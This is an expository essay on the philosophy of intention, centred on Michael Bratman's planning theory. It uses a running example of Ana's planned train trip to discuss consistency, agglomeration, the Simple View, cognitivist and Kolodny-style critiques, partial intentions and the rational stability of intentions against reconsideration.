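# Commitment as a mark of intention: consistency between intentions and resistance to reconsideration

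## What an intention commits an agent to

In the philosophy of action, an intention is a state that settles what an agent will do, now or later, whereas a desire only favours an option. Someone who intends to do something has stopped asking whether to do it and starts to plan around it. She looks for the means, rejects options that would get in the way, and reconsiders only if something gives her reason to. Philosophers call this commitment, and many of them think it distinguishes an intention from a wish. Computer scientists have built the idea into planning programs, and psychologists have looked for it in people.

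Much of the current discussion goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he developed a planning theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans that organise an agent's activity over time and with other people.

Suppose that on Monday Ana decides to take the 9:00 train on Friday to visit her sister, two hours away. She now needs a ticket, and when her dentist offers her an appointment at 10:00 on Friday, she has to decline it. The forecast changes every evening, but she does not reconsider the trip each time. The theory of commitment is meant to describe exactly what changed in Ana on Monday.

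### Intention, desire and prediction

Before Monday, Ana already wanted to see her sister, sleep late on Friday and get the dentist over with. She cannot have all of this, but there is nothing wrong with wanting it. Bratman (1984) gives a similar example in *Two Faces of Intention*. He can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, without being irrational, but he would be irrational if he intended both. Desire also "settles nothing" about what to do, as Alonso (2024) puts it in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, so a person can go on wanting something while still deliberating about it, and never look for a way to get it.

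An intention differs from a desire in more than strength. Even if Ana has no more desire to take the 9:00 train than the 9:30, she can settle on the 9:00 and plan her Friday around it.

Some philosophers doubt that this calls for a separate kind of state. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs, against critics who say such pairs cannot account for the basic facts about intending. The dispute may not matter much for designing an artificial agent. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that intentions deserve their own place in the design as long as they play a different role from mere desires, whatever they consist of. Likewise, even if Ana's intention is just a desire plus a belief, one can still ask whether that combination makes her buy the ticket and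 refuse the dentist.

Intention also differs from prediction. Ana may predict that she will be tired on Friday without taking any steps to become tired. If she wakes up fresh, her only mistake was a false belief. But if she intends to take the train and fails to, and not because of a false belief, the mistake lies in what she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits this contrast between mistakes of judgement and mistakes of performance to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

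Philosophers still disagree about whether an intention includes a prediction. "I intend to go, but I may not go" sounds odd, and several philosophers have concluded that whoever intends to do something believes that she will do it. Bratman answers with a cyclist who plans to stop at a bookstore on the way home. The cyclist knows that he tends to slip into "automatic pilot" on his bike, so he does not believe that he will stop, though he does not believe that he won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys replies in defence of the belief condition. Perhaps the cyclist only intends to try, or perhaps forming an intention just makes an agent more confident than she would otherwise be. Whichever side is right, an agent's accurate forecast of its own behaviour does not show that it intends anything, since Ana can forecast her tiredness just as accurately.

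People also speak of intention when they describe what someone is doing, as when Ana boards the train intentionally. On Monday evening she already intends to make the journey, though she has not yet taken any step towards it. Bratman rejects the natural view that whoever does a thing intentionally must intend to do it, which he calls the Simple View. In his counterexample, a player steers a missile at a target in each of two video games, one game per hand. Both games are difficult, and hitting either target earns a reward. The player knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if both missiles are about to strike, so he cannot hit both targets. He tries for both anyway, which seems sensible, and by skill he hits target 1. He hit it intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. Since he was trying just as hard for target 2, he intended to hit that as well. He would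 then be irrational, because he would have two intentions that he knows he cannot carry out together. But he is not irrational, so Bratman concludes that he did not intend to hit either target, though he may have intended to try for each.

The argument assumes that rational intentions must be consistent, so it cannot be evidence for that claim. Some philosophers argue instead that the player reasonably intends both hits, and conclude that the demand for consistency can be outweighed. On Bratman's reading, the case shows that someone can skilfully pursue a goal without intending to achieve it. Bratman has a separate reason for starting his account with intentions for the future. It sounds strained to say that Ana intends to board a train she is already boarding, and he takes this as a hint that we should understand future-directed intention first.

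### The two sides of commitment

Alonso says that the commitment in an intention has two sides on Bratman's 1987 account. The volitional side concerns action. If Ana still has her intention on Friday morning, she sees that it is time, and nothing interferes, she will normally at least try to board. A desire, by contrast, can last without leading to any attempt, and that does not make it defective. In Alonso's example, someone wants to see a film tonight, knows that the local cinema is showing it, and keeps wanting to see it all evening, but stays in with a novel.

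The reasoning-centred side of commitment covers the days before Friday. Once Ana has decided to take the 9:00, she faces problems that she did not have on Sunday, such as how to get to the station. If a neighbour could drive her at 7:30 but she has already planned a phone call for that time, she rules out the lift before comparing it with anything. She then chooses between the bus and a taxi by weighing price against speed. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), describes prior intentions as providing a "filter of admissibility" on the options that an agent considers. Ana's intention to take the train helps determine which options she weighs, rather than being weighed alongside price and speed. Bratman calls the reasons that intentions provide in this way framework reasons, and holds that their force ultimately comes from how well the whole practice of planning serves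 an agent's rational desires.

This side of commitment also includes persistence. Once Ana has decided, she is disposed to treat the matter as closed. Without that disposition, the rest of her commitment would be of little use to her, because she would buy a ticket on Tuesday and be deciding again on Wednesday whether to make the journey.

### Consistency, coherence and stability

Bratman calls a set of intentions weakly consistent if the agent could combine them into one plan that does not contradict itself, and strongly consistent if she could also carry out that whole plan if her beliefs were true. "Consistent" without a qualifier means strongly consistent. Ana's intentions to take the 9:00 train and to see the dentist at 10:00 are weakly consistent, but they are not strongly consistent, because she believes that the journey lasts two hours and that the dentist is in her own town. If she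 wrongly believed that the dentist worked on the train, her intentions would be strongly consistent, even though she could not in fact carry out both.

Agglomeration, in Bratman's formulation, is the principle that if it is rational for me to intend A and rational for me to intend B, it is not irrational for me to intend A and B together. Beliefs about what is likely do not combine in this way. Suppose Ana gives herself a 70 per cent chance of catching the train and, independently, a 70 per cent chance of finishing her sister's present by then, so she thinks each more likely than not. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so she should not think that she will more likely than not do both. Bratman therefore objects to defining an intention as willing an action plus believing it more likely than not, because such states would not fit together into larger plans.

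Means-end coherence requires an agent to settle in time on the means she believes necessary to what she intends. Ana can leave the ticket until Wednesday if she believes that seats will last until then. But she is incoherent if she believes that the last seats go on Wednesday evening, lets the evening pass without settling on buying a ticket, and still intends to take the train. She could have stayed coherent by buying the ticket or by giving up the trip.

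Consistency and coherence concern how an agent's attitudes fit together at one time, whereas stability is an intention's resistance over time to being reconsidered or dropped without good reason. What counts as a good reason depends on what the agent learns, and Bratman separates several cases. If Ana hears that the 9:00 train no longer runs, she has to reconsider, because she cannot rationally intend what she believes she cannot do. If she hears that the motorway is closed, she has one more reason to take the train and no need to reconsider. If the ticket costs more than she expected, or a friend turns out to be driving the same way, she has some reason to reconsider but is not required to. A forecast of drizzle does not give her even that reason, though a forecast of a storm that often stops trains might. Stability in this sense is a default with exceptions, so waiting for a train she knows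 is cancelled would not show greater stability.

Cariani distinguishes reconsideration from revision, which the phrase "changing one's mind" tends to blur. Reconsideration is reopening a settled question, while revision is changing the intention and then adjusting the other intentions that depended on it. Ana might think over her friend's offer of a lift on Wednesday and stay with the train, which is reconsideration without revision. If she accepts the lift, she has to return her train ticket, give her sister a new arrival time and cancel the taxi to the station. An observer who only counted abandoned plans would miss every case in which she reconsidered and kept her plan. In planning programs of the kind Cariani discusses, a separate component called the filter override makes a check that takes little computation and lets some incompatible options back into deliberation.

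### Why plans are partial

On Monday, Ana's plan includes only a train and a day. Cariani points out that plans are partial in two ways: they leave out details that any execution will have to include, and they often leave open when, or in what order, the agent will do things. Ana has not chosen a seat. She has to pack and buy a ticket, but her plan leaves the order open.

Bratman gives two reasons for Ana to decide on Monday rather than wait until Friday and do whatever looks best then. First, deliberation takes time and other resources, and at ten to nine on Friday she has no time to compare the train with the car and with staying at home. If she decides on Monday, she can act on that deliberation on Friday. Second, she needs to coordinate her actions with one another and with other people's. Once she has decided, her sister can arrange to be at the station, and Ana can tell a colleague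 that she won't be in.

Partial plans bring these advantages without requiring the agent to work out every detail in advance. If she drew up a full schedule on Monday, Thursday's news might overturn some of the details. With a partial plan, she settles the points that other arrangements depend on and leaves the rest until she knows more. However, an agent who keeps to her plans will sometimes pass over a better option that she would have taken had she stopped to think.

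If the gain comes from saving deliberation, an agent that can deliberate with almost no effort should gain little. Cariani accepts this, citing the computer scientists Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who observed that a separate filter may be redundant where deliberation is extremely simple. He doubts that deliberation is that simple in many ordinary planning problems, especially open-ended ones such as finishing a script. The argument from coordination seems to depend less on how hard deliberation is, because however fast Ana could think, her sister would still need to know when to be at the station.

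### Three claims about commitment

The description of Ana so far mixes three kinds of claim. The descriptive claim is that intentions tend to be consistent and stable. The normative claim is that they ought to be, and that an agent whose intentions are not is to that extent irrational. The constitutive claim is that a state without these tendencies is not an intention. Writers easily shift between these claims, partly because Bratman defends versions of more than one. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of his 2018 collection, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, presents the requirements on plans both as constitutive of what plans are and as demands of practical rationality. In the 1992 essay, Bratman calls resistance to reconsideration "a defining feature of intention", then mostly discusses when it is reasonable not to reconsider.

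Only observation can show whether the descriptive claim is true. Researchers would have to identify agents who have settled on something, using a test that does not presuppose persistence, and see whether those agents turn down conflicting options and do not reopen the question. Cariani distinguishes psychological evidence that people have such states from arguments that having them would be valuable. Proving that Ana would do better with stable intentions would not show that she has any.

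The normative claim needs arguments rather than data on how often people double-book, because even if everyone accepted clashing appointments, everyone might be irrational. Bratman's original argument was pragmatic: agents who meet these requirements get more of what they rationally want in the long run. Critics reply that the requirements are a myth or that other considerations can defeat them. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) concedes that pragmatic reasons for being a planner do not fully explain the force of the norms in a particular case, and adds an argument from self-governance. Simulations can inform the pragmatic argument by showing whether agents that keep their plans do better in a given environment, but they cannot show that Ana is irrational on the one occasion when breaking the rule would benefit her.

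The evidence for the constitutive claim is conceptual: how people use the notion of intention, what they say about particular cases, and whether a theory that defines the state in this way explains more than its rivals. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, supply data on usage. They asked people to fill a gap in a sentence with one of six verbs, three of desire (such as "want") and three of intention (such as "plan"). When the sentence described a woman who was moving to Europe and had "already given notice", 84 per cent chose a verb of intention. This fell to 41 per cent when the sentence mentioned only a move next year, and to 15 per cent when it described a childhood dream of moving some day. People evidently look for signs of commitment before they speak of intention, although the three sentences also differ in how soon the move would come, so commitment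 may not explain the whole drop. The result concerns the concept of intention and does not show whether people who give notice stick to their plans.

Alonso uses an imagined case to question how stable intentions are in themselves. Someone sits in a coffee shop doodling for no reason. If a stranger asks him the time, he answers and goes back to his doodle, so his intention has some stability. But if a neighbour he likes walks in, he drops it at once, and he would have dropped it for almost any other reason. Alonso concludes that a bare intention is less stable than philosophers usually suppose, and that ordinary intentions persist largely because of the reasons an agent has endorsed for them. He reserves the word "commitment" for an attitude more stable than intention, one that tends to last even when there are some good reasons to give it up. If he is right, Ana's steadiness through a week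 of bad forecasts may owe more to how much she cares about seeing her sister than to her having settled the question on Monday, and we could not tell which from her conduct alone.

Suppose Ana accepts the 10:00 appointment while still telling her sister that she will be on the 9:00 train. On the descriptive claim she is an exception to a tendency, and on the normative claim she is irrational. On the constitutive claim, taken strictly, she no longer intends to take the train, or never did, whatever she tells her sister. That strict reading would make the other two claims empty, because there could be no inconsistent intentions to observe or criticize. But in 1984 Bratman allowed that someone could intend to stop at the bookstore while believing that he would not, and called such a person irrational. A constitutive claim compatible with this must be about what a state tends to do in an agent,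 so Ana's single lapse does not refute it.

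## Arguments that intentions must fit together

Ana can keep wanting both the 9:00 train and the 10:00 dentist's appointment when she can't make both, but she should not intend both. In *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, Bratman (2016) asks why plans should differ from desires in this way.

Intentions must fit together in a way that desires need not, partly because desires come before a decision and intentions come after it. Desires can conflict harmlessly because an agent deals with the conflict by deciding. Once she has decided, she and other people make further arrangements based on that decision. If Ana intends both to meet her sister at the station and to see the dentist at the same hour, her sister drives to the station, the dentist keeps the hour free, and at least one of them waits in vain. Conflicting intentions are therefore a nuisance, but it is harder to explain why having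 them should be irrational. Philosophers have looked for the explanation in the usefulness of plans, the nature of belief and the idea of governing oneself.

### What the requirement forbids

Ana's intentions are strongly consistent, in Bratman's sense, if everything she intends could happen while everything she believes is true. If they are not, she is irrational, other things being equal. Bratman assumes that her beliefs do not contradict one another, since otherwise no intention could be strongly consistent with them.

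The requirement forbids a combination but does not settle which part of it Ana should give up. She can drop her intention to take the train or her intention to see the dentist, or she can find out that the journey is shorter than she thought. She does not have to believe that she will succeed in what she intends, as long as her beliefs do not rule out success. The requirement also allows backup plans. Bratman counts a conditional intention as fulfilled if its condition never comes true, so Ana can intend to take the train and intend to see the dentist if the train is cancelled.

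The requirement has to cover the whole set of intentions, because three intentions can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose Ana has 100 euros left this month and intends to spend 40 on a ticket, 40 on a present and 40 on dinner. She can afford any two of these but not all three. In *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, Núñez (2020) discusses a version for pairs called End Consistency, which says that an agent who intends one end should not intend another if she believes that achieving the other would prevent the first. No two of Ana's intentions break this rule. We need agglomeration to find the conflict by looking at pairs. If Ana should be able to intend to buy the ticket and the present together, for 80 euros, then that combined intention conflicts with her intention to buy dinner.

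### The two linked video games

Bratman used the requirement that intentions be consistent to argue against the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally intended to do it. Bratman starts with a single difficult game, in which the player doubts that he will hit the target but hits it through skill, and so intentionally. Bratman then adds a separate second game, in which the player tries just as hard and misses. On the Simple View, the player intended to hit both targets, and these intentions are consistent because he could have hit both. They become inconsistent only when Bratman links the games so that the player cannot hit both.

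The argument requires that it be sensible for the player to try for both targets, which is true only if the games are difficult enough. Suppose he has a probability *p* of hitting each target, independently, even when he plays both games at once, and that hitting both shuts down the machines and wins nothing. If he plays one game, he wins with probability *p*. If he plays both, he wins only by hitting exactly one target, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is greater than *p* when *p* is below one half. Playing both games raises his chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.42 if *p* is 0.30, but lowers it from 0.80 to 0.32 if *p* is 0.80.

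Defenders of the Simple View might object that the consistency requirement holds only for intentions about the future. Bratman replies that the player may have planned his games that morning as part of his day, and that we do not let people contradict themselves more freely about the present than about tomorrow. Defenders might also say that the reward justifies the inconsistency. But the player needs only to try for each target to have his best chance of the reward, and he can do that without intending outright to hit each.

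Or they might say that he intentionally hit one of the two targets, rather than target 1 in particular, which he could consistently intend. Bratman finds this plausible for someone with one gun who can only aim at the pair, or for someone who cannot see which target is in front of him. But the player in Bratman's example watches target 1 separately, adjusts his aim to it, and stops because he sees that he has hit it.

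*Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* (1996) argues that the example fails to disprove the Simple View, though the view is false for other reasons. Núñez collects the reasons some philosophers give for thinking that the player does intend both hits. Trying to do something may imply intending it, for instance, or an intention may just be a goal that one has settled on pursuing. For these philosophers, the example counts against the consistency requirement.

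Bratman replaces the Simple View with a looser connection between intention and intentional action. An intention's "motivational potential" is the range of things that an agent can do intentionally in carrying it out, which can include things he does not intend. If the player wants to hit target 1, for that reason intends to try, and succeeds through skill in the way he was trying, then he hits it intentionally. Similarly, a marathon runner who knows that he is wearing down his heirloom sneakers may do so intentionally without intending to. He gives no thought to how to wear them down, which is one sign that he does not intend it.

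Judged by his means-end reasoning, however, the player does seem to intend to hit target 1, because he works out how to hit it. He treats hitting it as people treat the ends they intend, except that he does not let it rule out trying for the other target. Bratman relies on this exception to deny that the player intends to hit target 1, since he thinks that what a person intends shows partly in how it constrains her other intentions. A critic who judges intention by means-end reasoning will conclude from the same behaviour that the player does intend to hit it.

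Núñez offers a weaker requirement that both sides could accept, adapted from an example about means-end coherence by the philosopher John Broome. You intend to fly to Venice tomorrow and have to wake at six, but your neighbour's donkey wakes you at six every morning. You need not intend to wake at six, because you do not believe that your waking depends on your intending it. Núñez applies the same idea to consistency. Under his requirement, which he calls End-Intention Consistency, an agent who intends one end should not intend another if she believes that *intending* the second would prevent the first. The player does not violate this requirement by intending to hit both targets, because he is not sure enough of his aim. If target 1 were so easy that he would hit it whenever he intended to, then in deciding to hit it he would be deciding not to hit target 2, and he would be irrational to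 intend both.

This weaker rule may be too weak for Bratman's purposes. Suppose Ana is so forgetful that she has no idea whether she would turn up at the dentist's. Then she does not believe that intending to go there would stop her from taking the train, so she can intend to do both without breaking the rule. Her sister and her dentist would still be right to complain. An agent can avoid the fault Núñez identifies, which is knowingly defeating one's own aims, and still make plans that nobody can rely on.

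### The argument from failed plans

Bratman originally gave a practical explanation of why intentions must be consistent. The ability to settle on a plan in advance helps with goals of almost every kind, and in 1984 Bratman called it "a kind of universal means". An inconsistent plan can't coordinate anything because nobody can carry it out.

Consistency should therefore be beneficial on the whole, but perhaps not every time. Bratman allows that some people, through a peculiarity of character, might pursue each of two incompatible goals well only if they intended to achieve each. In such a case, the general benefits of consistency do not explain why the agent should be consistent. Bratman's account has the same two-tier structure as rule consequentialism, which justifies a rule by its results and an act by the rule. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that it is "rule worship" to keep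 such a rule when you can see that breaking it would do more good, and the same objection applies here.

Peter Stone (2019), reviewing Bratman's 2018 collection for the journal *Metapsychology*, doubts that the practical explanation needs supplementing. If someone claimed that he intended to become a lawyer but had no intention of going to law school, which he knew he must, Stone would ask whether he was joking. He compares intentions to beds. People make beds to sleep on, and something that serves this purpose badly enough is not a bed. That seems right for someone whose plans never fit together. It is less helpful with a single double booking, because a bed with one broken slat is still a bed. We still want to know what is wrong with Ana's plan even when it happens to do her no harm.

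### The argument from belief

Other philosophers defend cognitivism, which Brunero's *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* defines as the view that rational requirements on beliefs can explain some of the requirements on intentions. Gilbert Harman held in *Practical Reasoning* (1976) that whoever intends to do something believes that she will do it. J. David Velleman went further in *Practical Reflection* (1989), treating an intention as a kind of belief that tends to make itself true because people want to understand what they are doing. On either view, if Ana intends to be on the train at 10:00 and at the dentist's at 10:00, she believes that she will be in two places at once. The ordinary rule against contradictory beliefs then explains her mistake, without a separate rule for intentions.

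This argument works only if intending to do something always includes believing that one will do it, and Bratman's cyclist casts doubt on that. Suppose he intends to stop at the bookstore and also to be home by six, but does not have time for both and is unsure that he will do either. His plans conflict even though he has no contradictory beliefs about what he will do.

A cognitivist could say that the cyclist does not intend either thing, or could require a weaker belief. Bratman considers the second option in discussing the philosopher Paul Grice, who analysed intending to do something as willing it and believing that one will do it as a result. If the theory requires only a belief that success is more likely than not, an agent can no longer safely combine her intentions into larger plans, as in the example of Ana's two 70 per cent chances. The theorist could drop the belief altogether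 and say that an intention is a willing that the agent is disposed to keep consistent with her other intentions. But the video-game player can reasonably will each of two incompatible hits, so the theorist still has to explain why some willings should be consistent when others need not be.

In later essays Bratman raised a different objection, based on mistakes about one's own mind. Suppose Ana intends to take the train, knows that she needs a ticket, and wrongly believes that she has already settled on buying one. Her beliefs about what she will do are consistent, but she is means-end incoherent because she has not settled on the means, so her fault cannot lie in those beliefs. The objection is more damaging to a cognitivist account of means-end coherence than to one of consistency, because if intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, conflicting intentions always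 involve conflicting beliefs, whether or not the person notices.

People also correct the two faults differently. Ana should look at the evidence to choose between contradictory forecasts, but she chooses between the train and the dentist by asking which matters more to her. It would be strange to ask instead which she is more likely to do. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* tries to remove this difference by reducing practical reasoning to a kind of theoretical reasoning, and both intentions and desires to beliefs.

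Even if that reduction succeeded, we could still ask why beliefs have to be consistent. According to the philosopher Marc-Kevin Daoust, Broome and many others are convinced that people ought to satisfy such requirements but cannot find a satisfactory argument for it, while Niko Kolodny has argued that there is no reason to be consistent. Cognitivism would still make some progress, because it would reduce what seemed to be two problems to one.

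### Kolodny's criticism and the appeal to self-governance

Kolodny criticizes the consistency requirement on intentions in *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008). He can agree that something is usually wrong when Ana double-books, but he thinks the reasons for and against each act already explain what is wrong. Since she cannot do both, she will fail to carry out at least one of her intentions, and she has no good reason to keep an intention that only wastes her time and the dentist's. If she follows her reasons, her intentions will normally be consistent without her aiming at consistency. Any further concern for consistency as such would be for what Kolodny elsewhere calls "psychic tidiness".

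Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, distinguish structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's attitudes, from substantive rationality, which is responding to reasons. Kolodny thinks that only reasons have authority, so he has to explain why incoherence feels like a fault in its own right. His explanation, the Transparency Account, is that the pressure to be coherent comes from the reasons the agent believes she has. Ana thinks she has good reason to catch the train, so it seems to her that she must give up whatever would stop her from catching it. Bridges, in *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality*, argues that this explanation fails and sketches an alternative that gives rationality a normative role of its own.

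Núñez's weaker rule, End-Intention Consistency, suggests a more conciliatory answer to critics who care only about reasons. Núñez points out that nobody has produced a case in which an agent seems to have most reason to violate the rule, so even these critics could accept that rational agents always satisfy it. But they could add that agents satisfy it because of their reasons, so this answer does not show that consistency has any authority of its own.

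In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman (2009) argues that self-governance normally gives an agent a reason to be consistent in the particular case. An agent governs herself when her conduct comes from attitudes that represent where she stands, and these attitudes have to form a reasonably coherent standpoint. If Ana intends to be on the train on Friday morning and also intends to be at the dentist's then, she has no coherent position on where to be, and whatever she does will go against something she has settled. If she has reason to govern her own life, she has reason to remove the clash, even when inconsistency would do her no harm.

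This explanation may miss some cases of inconsistency. If Ana absent-mindedly plans both to eat her last egg at breakfast and to bake it into a cake, her plans are inconsistent, but it would be an exaggeration to say that she has no standpoint. The explanation may also wrongly treat ambivalence as irrational. Someone torn between two careers lacks a single standpoint, but most people would call her ambivalent rather than irrational. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt regarded such ambivalence as a disease of the will, but fewer people will accept a defence of consistency that depends on his view than already accept the requirement itself. By 2017 Bratman was treating his principles about self-governance at a time as defeasible, with exceptions for trivial and tragic cases.

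Another worry is that people could create reasons simply by intending things. If a man intends to rob a bank and needs a gun to do it, a reason to be coherent might seem to give him a reason to get the gun. Bratman can answer that the man has a reason only to avoid the incoherent combination, which he can do by giving up the robbery. Kieran Setiya raises the harder case of an intention that the man cannot change, so that getting the gun is the only way left to become coherent. A defender of the self-governance account could reply that someone who cannot give up an intention is not governing himself in that matter, so self-governance gives him no reason to get the gun.

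Of the three explanations, self-governance deals best with the single occasion, where the practical explanation was weakest. But it depends on a premise that Kolodny need not accept, that the agent has reason to govern herself in Bratman's sense. In 2017 Bratman argued that agents who can plan and govern themselves over time are under rational pressure to have self-governance as an end. The argument does not apply to agents without those capacities, even if their plans fit together well.

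### Twenty intentions

Suppose Ana intends to do twenty things this month, no two of which conflict. She gives each an independent 95 per cent chance of success, so the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Each intention seems perfectly reasonable. By agglomeration, she should also be able to intend all twenty together, although she thinks she will probably not do them all.

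She has not yet broken the consistency requirement. All twenty things could happen, and she thinks a failure is likely without believing outright that there will be one. But with a hundred such entries, the chance that all of them succeed would be about 0.6 per cent, and any sensible person would believe that something would go wrong. If that belief were true, she could not carry out her whole plan, so she would be irrational under a literal reading of the requirement.

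The same problem arises for beliefs in the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain some mistakes. Sam Shpall discusses the version for intentions in *The Calendar Paradox* (2016). Bratman includes "preface-analogue cases" among the exceptions to his principles.

If intending to do something involves believing that one will succeed, Ana should not intend the whole month, and a cognitivist has to restrict agglomeration. If it does not, she can intend to get through all twenty entries, much as the cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore. This combined intention would be useful because it would give her a reason to check the travel times between appointments and leave some slack, but she should not promise anyone that all twenty will happen. With a hundred entries, it seems better to say that she intends each one,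 and intends to keep them from interfering with each other, but does not intend the whole.

Cancelling one plan would resolve Ana's double booking but would barely improve her odds with the calendar. If she cancels one of the twenty entries, the chance that all the others succeed is 38 per cent, hardly better than before. She has no chance of keeping both clashing appointments, but if she cancels the dentist, she has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the other. It makes sense to demand that she revise her plans when doing so would remove an obstacle. The accumulated risk in her calendar is not that sort of obstacle, because she would have to cancel most of her month to get rid of it.

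### Rival plans and partial intentions

Sometimes an agent has good reason to keep incompatible plans going. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), calls her attitude to each plan a partial intention. She partially intends to do something if she intends it as one of several ways of reaching an end. Ana might fully intend to be at her sister's by noon while keeping both a seat on the train and a friend's offer of a lift. She partially intends to take the train and partially intends to accept the lift. She can prepare for both, but partial intentions do not agglomerate, so she is not committed to travelling both ways.

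Her intention is partial because of its place in her plan, so she could have a partial intention that she is very confident of carrying out. A partial intention also need not be conditional. The intention to take the lift if the train is cancelled is conditional, and it already meets Bratman's consistency requirement. The video-game player, by contrast, pursues both targets at the same moment and does not wait for either attempt to fail. On Holton's description, he fully intends to win the reward and partially intends to hit each target.

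Bratman would say that the player intends to *try* to hit each target. This description and Holton's allow exactly the same shots. Holton's better explains how the player plans his aim around hitting target 1, but Bratman's keeps a single consistency rule for all intentions. On either description, the player's attitude serves only some of the purposes of an ordinary intention. For example, if Ana only partially intends to take the train, her sister can count on her being at lunch but should not drive to the station to meet her.

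### Norms and actual minds

Even if one of these philosophers is right about why Ana ought to turn down the dentist, she might turn him down for a different reason. She might care about knowing where she stands, notice that she was predicting the impossible, or simply compare the two appointments and find one of them pointless. She would make the same phone call in each case, and the arguments don't establish which reason moved her. They support only the conclusion that an agent who has intentions, and has reason to coordinate or govern her life, should not let those intentions clash. The video game suggests that it will be hard to test for intentions from behaviour, because an observer could not tell from the two shots whether the player intended to hit each target, intended to try, or had two partial intentions.

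## Arguments for not reopening a settled question

On Wednesday a friend tells Ana that he is driving toward her sister's place on Friday and has a free seat. Her plans already fit together, so consistency gives her no reason to consider the offer or to ignore it. She could compare the lift with the train, or thank him and keep her existing plan.

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what looks best given what one now knows. If the information changes, there is no general reason to go on acting on the report. On this view, Ana's intention to take the train is exactly as stable as her reasons for taking it. Bratman thinks intentions are more stable than that. He claims it is often reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have dropped after reconsidering it. This sounds odd at first, because it allows Ana to be reasonable in taking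 the train even when a little more thought would have led her to go in her friend's car instead.

### The price of thinking again

Bratman's first defence of the claim is that thinking costs something. Let *p* be the chance that reconsidering would lead Ana to change her plan, *g* the gain if it did, and *c* the cost of thinking it over. In the simplest model, she should reconsider only if

*p* × *g* > *c*.

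Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the lift would turn out better, in which case it would save her 20 minutes, and working this out would take 3 minutes. The expected gain from reconsidering is 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute, less than the 3 minutes it would take, so she should not reopen the question. If the times stayed the same, she should reopen it only if the chance were above 15 per cent.

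Comparing the car with the train takes three minutes because, as Bratman points out, an intention becomes connected with other plans. Ana has ordered a taxi to the station and told her sister when to expect her, so she has to check whether the lift fits with those arrangements. If she switches, she also has to spend time, *r*, on the phone calls, so the condition becomes *p* × (*g* − *r*) > *c*. If the calls take 8 minutes, her expected gain falls to 0.6 minutes, and the chance of a change would have to exceed 25 per cent to meet the condition.

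Bratman sorts cases by whether reconsidering would change the agent's intention. In a "wouldn't-change" case, Ana would think about the lift and stay with the train. Her intention is then stable only because her reasons for it are still good enough, which Davidson could accept. (If Alonso is right that ordinary intentions last mainly because of the reasons behind them, much everyday steadiness is of this kind.) In a "would-change" case, she would switch to the lift, and Bratman asks whether switching would benefit her enough to make reconsidering worthwhile. If not, she does better to keep the plan, even though she would have abandoned it on reflection. Her intention then makes a difference that her reasons for taking the train do not explain.

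These categories depend on facts that Ana does not have on Wednesday. If the lift would in fact save her 20 minutes and thinking about it would take 3, reconsidering would be worth it. She may still be right not to reconsider, just as someone can be right not to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

She also has to estimate *p* and *g*, and doing that carefully might take as long as deciding about the lift. The filter override in a planning program avoids this difficulty because it takes little computation, but Cariani points out that such a quick check can only be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would conclude. In 2024 he proposed that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible prospect is valuable enough on some single dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For Ana that dimension might be price, so a free lift would catch her attention before she had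 worked out anything about the route.

### Being someone others can plan around

Bratman's second ground for stability is coordination, which would matter even if deliberation took no time or effort. He imagines planning to meet someone for lunch. If he knows that the other person does not easily reopen such arrangements, he is more willing to make them and to go out of his way to keep them. People therefore put pressure on one another to be steady. Similarly, someone starting a book can more easily justify early sacrifices if she knows that she won't treat every setback as an excuse to reconsider the whole project. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, goes beyond this appeal to usefulness. He argues that the ability to settle one's future conduct makes possible activities with a new temporal structure.

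The argument from coordination supports keeping plans more directly than it supports leaving questions closed. Ana's sister is no worse off if Ana lies awake on Wednesday comparing the car with the train, as long as Ana arrives when she said she would. Reconsideration harms her sister only if it makes Ana late or more likely to change the arrangement. Other people could still rely on an agent who could reconsider everything without effort or delay and almost always reached the same answer.

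Bratman also describes a "snowball effect", in which acting on an intention changes the world in ways that make it more sensible to continue. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) lists this among Bratman's supports for stability. By Wednesday, Ana has ordered the taxi and her sister has swapped a shift, so the train is a better choice than it was on Monday. But these are ordinary reasons for taking the train, and Ana would find them if she reconsidered, provided she counted only the future consequences of changing the plan and not what she had already spent. They support keeping the plan if she reconsiders it, but they don't give her a reason to avoid reconsidering, as the effort of thinking does.

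### Three ways of leaving a question closed

In his 1987 book, Bratman distinguished three ways in which people reconsider an intention or fail to. The most common is nonreflective. Ana hears the offer and says "Thanks, I've got a ticket" without asking herself whether to think about it. The second is policy-based. She applies a general policy of not reopening travel plans once she has paid for them. The third is deliberative. She asks herself whether the offer is worth thinking about, perhaps with something like the inequality in mind, and decides that it isn't. She can also reopen the question in any of these ways. A loud announcement may start her reconsidering before she has decided to, she may have a policy of checking every booking the night before, or she may decide to set aside an hour for it.

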